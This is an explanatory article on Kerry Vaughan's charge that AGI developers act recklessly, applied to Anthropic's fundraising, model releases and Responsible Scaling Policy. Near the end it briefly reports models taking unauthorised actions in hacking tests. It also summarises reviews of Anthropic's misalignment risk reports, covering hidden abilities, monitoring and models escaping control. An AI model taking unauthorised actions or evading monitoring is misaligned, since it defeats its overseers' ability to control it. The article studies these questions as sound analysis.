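# Kerry Vaughan's criticism of Anthropic

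## Who Kerry Vaughan is, and what Anthropic says it is for

Kerry Vaughan, a former staff member of the Centre for Effective Altruism, used Twitter (now X) in 2022 to criticise the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Vaughan objected to people trying to build such a system while knowing it could be catastrophic. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fits that description more openly than any other developer. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and started Anthropic in 2021. The company says its purpose is safety, and it now competes with OpenAI to build the world's most capable AI systems. Applied to Anthropic, the criticism is that a company founded to make AI safe speeds up the race it warns about.

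Arguments over this charge concern Anthropic's fundraising and model releases, its ties to effective altruism, and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its own models.

### Vaughan's public role

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, and it was a large early source of money and staff for AI safety. Vaughan worked for one of its central organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism, from 2014 to 2019, according to the profile *Kerry Vaughan* on the movement's website, which also lists a doctorate in philosophy with a specialism in applied ethics and value theory. By January 2022 he had moved to the research organisation Leverage Research. Fowler (2022), in *Kerry Vaughan on the history of science and building intellectually generative communities*, introduced him as its programme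 manager for Early Stage Science. He studied how young fields of science had managed to produce knowledge, mainly electricity, and how failures in scientific ethics related to slowdowns in scientific advance. The second topic is related to his criticism of AI developers a few months later, though saying that one led to the other would be a guess.

Vaughan had also written about EA as an insider. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) sorted ways of spreading the movement's ideas by how likely each is to preserve their nuance. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, he commented mostly on the movement's affairs, such as conference ticket prices and charities' habit of raising money in December. He shared a critic's worry about the quality of reasoning in the EA community. He also defended the company of like-minded people, arguing that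 those who accept the same premises make intellectual progress more easily.

None of those comments is about Anthropic. Searches by name, Twitter handle and subject also found no post by Vaughan about the company, though such posts may well exist, since old posts on X are hard to reach from outside the site. The detailed arguments against Anthropic come from other people, who are responsible for their own versions of them. When the company or its supporters reply, they are replying to those people, not to Vaughan. A short exchange from 2022 does carry Vaughan's name, but it is about OpenAI.

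### The exchange about OpenAI

Around June 2022 Spencer Greenberg, who hosts a podcast about ideas, told his Twitter followers that Vaughan had been criticising groups that try to build AGI, and asked what they thought. In Greenberg's paraphrase, Vaughan held that developers who know the risks and carry on anyway are "recklessly putting the world in danger". By the standard of Vaughan's own 2017 article, a one-sentence secondhand summary is a poor way to spread an argument. Greenberg named no company. Anthropic was then about a year old, had not released a model to the public, and would not publish the RSP until September 2023, so Vaughan cannot have had in mind most of the conduct that Anthropic's critics now discuss.

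Even in paraphrase, the charge of recklessness combines a factual premise, that these people know the danger, with a moral conclusion, that they should not be doing this. The premise matters because recklessness requires knowledge. Someone who drives down a hill with failed brakes may be careless, but is reckless only if they know the brakes have failed.

Michael Page, responding to Greenberg's question, was glad that people were having the conversation but disputed the premise that AI developers were aware of the risks. Page thought that nobody had laid out the case very clearly, and that people in EA tended to assume it when they should have been arguing for it. Page added that anyone who claims that building a certain machine will kill everybody rightly takes on a high burden of proof.

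Vaughan found this interesting and used OpenAI as a test case. Conversations about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, had seemed "pretty foundational to its creation", Vaughan wrote, so one would have expected people there to discuss the subject fairly widely. Vaughan asked whether that was just not the case. Page joked in brackets about adding the necessary caveats, then answered, "In short, correct."

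This is weak evidence. It is one person's brief remark, and it leaves open how many of OpenAI's staff had thought about the matter and what their leaders believed. But it describes something plausible. OpenAI started in December 2015 amid publicity about stopping computers from taking over. It then needed excellent machine-learning researchers, who were scarce. Requiring each of them to take extinction seriously would have shrunk the pool further, perhaps so much that OpenAI could no longer compete. Each hire could make sense by itself, and after some years only a minority of the people doing the work would care about the reason the company was founded, even if nobody had abandoned the mission. The founders' motives may also have been mixed from the start, with some worried about what a rival would do with AGI and others simply keen on the technology.

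Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted in the thread that poor exposition was the problem. He argued that it is very hard to persuade people that their job does more harm than good, and that better arguments do little when their salary depends on it. He was partly right, but machine-learning researchers could have talked about AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning, and many of them had other attractive jobs open to them. Embarrassment probably explains much of their reluctance. In 2022 AGI still sounded like science fiction to much of the field, and a former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory recalled that raising its dangers even over lunch was a faux pas, partly because it implied that colleagues were doing something wrong.

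How much the researchers are to blame depends on which explanation one accepts. Vaughan's charge of recklessness mostly fails if they had never come across a good statement of the argument, but they are much closer to the people Vaughan described if they avoided the argument because of what they would lose by accepting it.

All of this concerns OpenAI, and Page's answer does not carry over to Anthropic, where the limited evidence about staff points the other way. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Page had told Vaughan much the same four years earlier. By Coxon's account, Anthropic staff understand the risks well and are "locked in a race to get there first". He thought neither company was acting responsibly. Some sceptics doubt that such warnings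 are sincere and suspect AI companies of advertising the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Fortune (2026) reported a day later that Coxon had told the public his own fears were no "marketing stunt".

One departing employee's account is limited evidence, but Anthropic would hardly disagree with Coxon about awareness, since it has always said it is aware of the danger. It therefore cannot use Page's defence that nobody explained the risks, and it needs a reason for building the technology despite knowing them.

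### Anthropic's case for itself

Anthropic's stated reason for existing is older than any of its products, and explaining it requires a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at the time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. In practice, capabilities and safety work overlap, because a technique that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. An AI race is competition in which each developer moves faster than it otherwise would because rivals might get ahead. Companies that are all working quickly are not in a race in this sense unless at least some of them would slow down if the others did.

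Anthropic's case starts from a forecast that has held up well. In 2023 it argued that rapid progress in AI would probably continue. AI systems were approaching human performance on a wide range of tasks, yet training one still cost far less than a scientific project like the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so developers could spend much more. Anthropic added that people are bad at recognising exponential growth in its early phases and tend to expect that things will soon return to normal.

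Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful developer that stays out does not prevent it, but leaves the work to developers who care less about safety. It therefore considers it better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Coxon described his former colleagues' theory in much the same way. In Fortune's summary, they believe that no rival will act as responsibly as Anthropic, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely.

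Working at the frontier is also supposed to let safety researchers study the most capable models first hand and give governments more reason to listen to the company. Anthropic also hopes for what it calls a race to the top, in which a leading company with good safety practices pushes rivals to copy them. If Anthropic adopted a precaution, customers, officials and prospective employees would notice, and a rival without it would begin to look unsafe and adopt it as well. Competition, which ordinarily tempts developers to cut corners on safety, would then raise the standard.

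But both effects depend on Anthropic's success. Rivals have little reason to copy a company that is far behind them. To keep up, Anthropic has to do capabilities work and sell the results, and the better it does this, the more reason its rivals have to hurry. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows both sides of the company. It describes the firm as "an AI safety and research company", and its entries for two consecutive days in November 2026 announce two new models that "set a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences" and the start of the roadshow for a public share sale.

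Anthropic's founders could instead have stayed out of the business and pressed governments to make every developer pause, or at least work more safely. A defender of Anthropic can answer that governments may never agree to this, and that a frontier company has a better chance of persuading them than an outside campaigner. The second claim is more doubtful, because although a frontier company has more influence with officials, they also know it has products to sell.

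It helps to write the whole argument as an inequality. Let *q* be the chance that Anthropic is the first to build AGI. Let *D* be the amount by which a catastrophe is less likely if Anthropic gets there first than if another company does. Let *I* be the reduction in risk that comes from Anthropic's influence on everyone else, through its safety research, its political advocacy and the race to the top. Let *S* be the extra risk that Anthropic creates by making the whole field move faster. Then Anthropic's presence at the frontier lowers the total risk only if

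*q* × *D* + *I* > *S*

As an invented example, if Anthropic has a one in four chance of being first, and its being first would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 12%, then *q* × *D* is two percentage points. If its influence on others reduces the risk by another point, Anthropic does good on balance so long as it adds less than three points of risk by speeding up development. This calculation measures Anthropic's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the company. A critic can therefore grant that Anthropic is the most responsible developer, which makes *D* positive, and still think that it should not exist.

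The size of *D* depends heavily on how hard the technical problem turns out to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is neither an admirer nor an enemy of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it "a frustrating company" that has made real sacrifices to take bold stands and has also done deeply disappointing things. He considered its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thought Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes that the problems of AI safety are difficult but solvable with its approaches. If the problems are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads, and *D* shrinks. If the benefit of Anthropic's being first falls from eight points to two and the other invented figures stay the same, the company can add only one and a half points of risk before it does more harm than good.

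Two people can therefore agree about everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about whether it should be doing those things. For the same reason, a company can be the best available developer and still fall short of what the situation requires, which Mowshowitz thinks is perfectly possible.

Anthropic does not deny that speed and safety can conflict. In 2026, Fortune reported, it announced steps meant to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", while it was preparing to sell shares and competing hard with OpenAI and Chinese developers. Outsiders can do little to measure *D*, which depends on a technology that nobody has built yet. They have more evidence about *S*, because the company's funding rounds and release dates are public.

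## Do Anthropic's fundraising and model releases speed up the race?

Funding rounds and release dates show how fast Anthropic is moving. To show that the company speeds up the race, a critic also has to connect its growth to what other developers do. No known post by Vaughan attempts this, so the case comes from other critics.

Anthropic spends investors' money on compute, the chips and electricity that train and run AI models. More compute makes better models possible, and better models attract customers and more investors. Rivals see this and speed up their own work or raise more money, which gives Anthropic a reason to do the same.

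### From money to rivals

Good evidence supports the early links, some of it from Anthropic's founders. In January 2020, while they still worked at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and several other future founders published a paper on scaling laws. It showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, compute and size. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck for investors, which the news site TechCrunch obtained, described a model that would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. In the deck, Anthropic also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That prediction would help persuade investors that there is a race and that investing late would be a waste. It has not come true so far. In September 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) still described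 Anthropic and OpenAI as being in steep competition.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, made one of the fullest cases on LessWrong that Anthropic has sped up the race. Ellen calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI while giving safety as their reason, and mainly blames them for scaling up the GPT models quickly at OpenAI and then starting a company that competed on capabilities. In Ellen's view, no safety research at Anthropic has been important enough to make up for the lost time. Ellen admits that the post is not a balanced analysis. It skips many nuances and leaves out good things that Anthropic's staff have done, which Ellen says "feels unfair". Ellen also concedes that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI in releasing models, but still considers it reckless.

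The charge about GPT has support elsewhere. *What just happened?*, an essay on alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argues that they did much to advance the frontier over the last decade and helped the leading companies do so "under the banner of safety". But GPT-3 came out in 2020, before Anthropic existed. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept scaling models there, and OpenAI would have kept much of the team that built GPT-3. Their departure may even have slowed OpenAI for a while. So even if Amodei's career as a whole has sped up AI, founding Anthropic may not have.

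The accusation depends mostly on its last link, that Anthropic's progress speeds up its rivals, and this has the least direct evidence. AI companies do react to one another. After GPT-3, the head of Google's AI research failed to persuade the company's executives to put much more money into language models, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red". Amodei has cited the same events in Anthropic's defence, saying in an interview that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of that winter and that Google's reaction might be ten times more important than anything else.

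He was right that Anthropic did not start the boom, since it had no public chatbot at the time. But in making this defence, he also accepts the critics' premise that one company's release can change a rival's plans. If one chatbot could do this to Google, a good enough version of Claude could do it to OpenAI. However, it is harder to find an equally well-documented case of a rival changing its plans because of Claude.

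### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

For a time Anthropic seemed to have a plan for avoiding this effect. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI closely, talked with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Branwen came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for its safety research, but would release only second-best models to the public, catching up only after someone else had raised the standard. The plan makes sense because competitors don't lose customers to an unreleased model. The first two generations of Claude fit the plan well enough, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

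Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, had understood much the same from Amodei. He believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. His comment about this is no longer online, and the reports of it by other people don't make clear when he and Amodei spoke.

These accounts came out because of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and advertised as better than its competitors' models. Anthropic also said that frequent updates would follow. Critics on LessWrong argued that the announcement was misleading either way, because if Claude 3 was better, Anthropic was pushing the frontier after letting people believe it would not, and if it was no better, the advertising was wrong.

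Claude 3 did much better than GPT-4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only slightly better on other tests, and a newer version of GPT-4 outperformed it. Anthropic's defenders could fairly say that matching a model OpenAI had released a year earlier was compatible with staying behind the frontier. That defence no longer holds, because Anthropic now advertises its models as setting new standards.

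Another defence is that Anthropic never promised as much as people thought. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, said that when he looked into the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He thought the strategy was to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work and to think carefully about when to release models. Amodei's public statements are mostly consistent with this. In one interview he said that Anthropic should not be racing ahead or building models "way bigger" than those of other organisations, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could easily hear a promise to stay one step behind, although his words commit Anthropic to very little.

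The pitch deck is harder to reconcile with what Branwen and Moskovitz heard, because a company that always waits for others to release first does not usually get too far ahead to catch. Branwen saw no direct contradiction, arguing that Anthropic could keep its best model private and still be so strong that new competitors gave up, much as Intel and AMD long deterred others from making processors by holding improvements in reserve. Others doubted that anyone would raise billions by promising never to sell a substantially better product than the main competitor. Branwen replied that OpenAI had told its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and had raised tens of billions anyway.

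No written promise to hold back is publicly known. Some Anthropic employees later told a critic that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's working priority a couple of years earlier. Most likely, Anthropic did mean to hold back for a while, changed its mind around the time ChatGPT turned the field into a business, and did not tell the people who had relied on the earlier plan. That silence is less serious than a lie, but it was convenient for Anthropic, because engineers who would not have worked for a company racing to build AGI had a reason to join one that seemed to be staying out of the race. Anthropic did little to correct them.

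The change also weakened Anthropic's case for being at the frontier. Releasing only second-best models helped keep *S* in the inequality above, the extra risk from speeding up the field, close to zero. Once Anthropic gave this up, its presence at the frontier had to do more good to justify the risk.

### Would rivals have got there anyway?

Anthropic's defenders usually reply that AI would be advancing about as fast without it. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. If he and Moskovitz had declined, he says, ordinary venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He thinks critics who believe AI would arrive much later without his investment are wrong. But he accepts that their criticism is fair under a decision theory in which people choose as if they were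 also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do.

Whole companies face the same problem. Anthropic can say that its own departure would change little, and so can OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although all three leaving at once might change a great deal. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that this would delay AGI by five to ten years, because most other developers follow the leaders. The commenter's example was o1, with which OpenAI showed in 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering could greatly improve it. Researchers elsewhere had been experimenting with similar ideas, but they put large resources into them only after OpenAI's release. The estimate of five to ten years is probably too high now that Chinese developers compete so strongly, but the example does show that a leader's release can influence where other developers invest.

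A related defence is that criticism from people who care about AI safety mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones build advanced AI first. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this worry, and *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, an AI Impacts essay by Katja Grace, sets it out in order to dispute it. Similarly, if every researcher who fears a catastrophe refuses to do capabilities work, the people who fear it least may do it instead, after only a short delay. How much this matters depends on whether worried employees change what their company does.

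The inequality above can also be put in terms of time, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if other companies lead and 15% if Anthropic leads, and that Anthropic's entry makes it the leader 30% of the time. The average risk is then

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 15% = 18.5%

In this example, Anthropic's entry cuts the risk by 1.5 points, so the added speed must raise it by less than that for Anthropic to do more good than harm. If each year of lost preparation adds two points of risk (another invented figure), Anthropic does more harm than good by bringing AGI forward by more than nine months. If its chance of leading is only 10%, the limit falls to three months.

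The calculation leaves out Anthropic's influence on others, for which there is at least one good piece of evidence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of safety framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because the British government asked the leading companies to set out such policies before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published theirs. But Anthropic had been promoting the idea to British and American officials, which is roughly how a company at the frontier is supposed to use its position. A small research group with no products would have found it harder to set that example.

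Some people outside the company even welcome what it did. A safety researcher who once worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, wrote that it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, and that the world would probably be worse off if its staff had resisted more. The researcher also thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour on this point. These opinions are compatible, because a company can mislead people about a policy that turns out to be right.

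Other critics reject such calculations altogether. They think competing to build something that could kill everyone is wrong in the way that murder is wrong, and that a person who kills one stranger to stop an assassin from killing two is still a murderer. They care about consequences, but they think people who follow firm rules get better results than people who estimate the consequences of each act, because such estimates are often wrong. Firm rules seem especially useful when the person making the estimate owns shares in the company. These critics also think that if an AI company worth billions of dollars closed down for fear of human extinction, it would alarm the public and its rivals' employees more than any warning could.

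A defender of Anthropic can answer that the rule against murder works because almost everyone follows it, whereas other developers would keep building AI if Anthropic stopped. Few people think a country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. This disagreement is about ethics, and better data on the AI industry would not settle it.

### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's growth in 2026 confirmed the first part of the critics' argument. In February it raised $30 billion. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) contrasted the safety laboratory of 2021 with the frontier company worth $380 billion that it had become. In June Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). OpenAI is preparing its own offering at a reported valuation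 of more than $1 trillion, so it is difficult to believe the suggestion, sometimes made by Anthropic's defenders, that money given to Anthropic is money OpenAI cannot spend. The suggestion may have been partly true when AI investors were scarcer.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September added an insider's testimony. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", a version of the counterfactual defence. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, replied in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic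 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

This is good evidence that a race exists and that Anthropic feels its pressure. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic adds to the pressure on others, because Coxon and Marks could see their own company's reasons much better than its rivals'. Still, people at several companies say they would like to go slower, and if they mean it, this is a race in the strict sense. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, called for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by late July, 533 worked for Anthropic and 330 for OpenAI. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

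Development slowed somewhat in 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated tests of hacking ability in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training one on 28 August.

A defender can argue from this that OpenAI would have carried on if Anthropic had stopped for longer. But a pause by companies that keep their researchers and chips is weak evidence of how much later AGI would arrive if Anthropic had never existed, or had kept to second-best models after 2022.

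## Does the Responsible Scaling Policy hold Anthropic back?

No post by Vaughan about the Responsible Scaling Policy has come to light. But the policy matters a great deal to his criticism, because a company that will stop at a fixed level of danger, whatever its rivals do, is racing only up to that level. The policy is a much weaker answer to the charge of recklessness if Anthropic can change the level when rivals get close.

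### How the early versions worked

From September 2023 to February 2026, the core of the policy was a promise that if a model could do certain dangerous things, Anthropic would not train or deploy further until it had matching protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of this kind, describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

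The process began with a rough check of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one that staff had tested thoroughly. Staff ran full tests if the new model had either four times the effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. They might examine, for example, whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon. They had to test it without its safety training, because a thief or a clever user might get around that training. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

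Staff then compared the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that Anthropic had set beforehand. If the company could not show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

A model over the threshold needed a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), a tier of safety and security measures. ASL-2, the baseline, included security that would stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required stronger defences against misuse and security that could keep out criminal gangs and most other attackers. ASL-4 security would have to protect against theft by states, but Anthropic had not yet worked out the details.

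If the ASL-3 measures were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary ones that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to pause training any equally capable model until the security was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest steps. Its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" on its staff decided whether a model had passed.

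### What became of the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company had previously promised to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

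The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious employees, up to the chief executive, and the risk that the model itself has harmful goals. Anthropic's own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and its safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still be unable to show that its model is safe.

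The company still uses ASLs to describe its current protections, and promises to keep measures at least as strong as ASL-3 against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It no longer defines levels for future models because it found lists of specific controls too rigid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
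|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic uses equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraws the model or pauses training | No general duty to pause | No general duty to pause, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |
| Standard for more dangerous future models | Higher ASLs | A strong argument for safety, as a recommendation to the industry | As in 3.0 |
| Threshold for dramatic acceleration | One year's scale-up equals two average years from 2018–2024 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |
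| Who sees the risk assessments inside the company | Some staff, with minimal redactions | All regular-clearance staff, in full | At least 200 employees in full, other regular-clearance staff with minimal redactions |

The policy's remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic must delay if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and that Anthropic's own precautions are worse than theirs. If a competitor finds a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar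 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not slow down.

Under the policy, Anthropic has to wait when it is far ahead or when all its serious rivals are careful. It does not have to wait in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case its critics worry about most. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may also pause in other circumstances, which any company may do without a policy.

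### Can a company bind itself?

Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic that Mowshowitz reprinted in October 2026. Calvin objected that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" if Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risks. He also complained that Anthropic had added a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that places no binding requirements on models it uses only internally. Amodei replied at length and, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended both as necessary for flexibility.

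The texts support Calvin on the central point. They also show that Anthropic was loosening the policy long before version 3. Mikhail Samin, another critic, has listed commitments that the company weakened, and Anthropic's changelogs confirm that there were quite a few. In October 2024 it extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. It also removed a duty to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against employees with access to the systems that process model weights.

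Version 3 of the policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the table of thresholds, leaving only chemical and biological ones. The meaning of catastrophe has also changed. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The current version's examples are threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

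Not every change weakened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of its board, the power to demand an outside review. Several of the weaker rules also have sensible explanations. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months made its staff rush. It excluded more insiders from the threats ASL-3 security must guard against because the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and few employees could steal a model anyway. But the criticism can hold even if each change was reasonable. If Anthropic can find a good reason to relax each rule when it becomes burdensome, outsiders cannot rely on the rules that remain.

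Anthropic's main reason for version 3 is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. This is the argument for having Anthropic at the frontier, now applied to when it should stop. It has the same weakness, since OpenAI could give the same reason for carrying on.

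An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The employee acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably.

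The employee was right about the text. In the first version Anthropic wrote that the framework would evolve, and a footnote to version 2.2 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The footnote applied only if the rival's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in pressing the American government to regulate. In February 2026, before it had needed this exception, Anthropic removed the general promise. It conceded that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones pressed on, "has not yet arisen".

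A defender can fairly reply that a promise nobody expects a company to keep has little value, and that Anthropic did better to say so early than to break its word during a crisis. Conditional promises also give rivals a reason to behave well, because a competitor that adopts strong safeguards makes it harder for Anthropic to go without them. The value of this incentive depends on how likely it is that all the leading developers will be able to make strong safety arguments at the same time. That seems unlikely without government action, since Chinese companies are close behind the American ones. Anthropic itself thinks government action is probably the best way to put its recommendations into effect.

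### The policy in practice

The old policy changed what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. These protections include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content and sometimes block legitimate scientists. Amodei lists the biological safeguards among the steps that have cost Anthropic most commercially. But the protections did not stop the company from releasing the model or training its successors.

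Anthropic's record on the policy's smaller rules is mixed. Anthropic (2026) admitted that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which a model can do the whole job of a junior researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the rule then in force, a model counted as having crossed the threshold if Anthropic could not rule it out. Although Anthropic had decided that the model was below the threshold, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the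 model, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the threshold. The rule had clearly become hard to apply, though the timing does not prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape it.

Version 3 relies on public reporting instead. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a risk report that explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing unintended goals) from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap is a serious lapse in the protections Anthropic promises to maintain, although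 the public might not have heard of it without the reporting requirement.

Outside reviewers have tested the reasoning in these reports. Anthropic had argued earlier, in February, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed responsible scaling policies, examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and did not think the report adequately supported it.

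In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's case on misalignment. Anthropic had argued, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its monitoring would probably catch many of the harmful actions that remained possible. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version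 made its monitoring look weaker to them than the published evidence did.

The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reasons for METR's verdict matter more than the verdict itself, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which would remove any safety that comes from their limits. The review also triggered no action. Under the policy, outside reviewers can criticise a risk report in public, but the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide whether to go ahead. A deeper difficulty, which Cotra (2026) identified in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

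In November Anthropic reached the most serious threshold in the policy, the one for AI-accelerated progress. Version 3.4 defines it as double the earlier rate of progress, where automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly growth factor is squared. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency:

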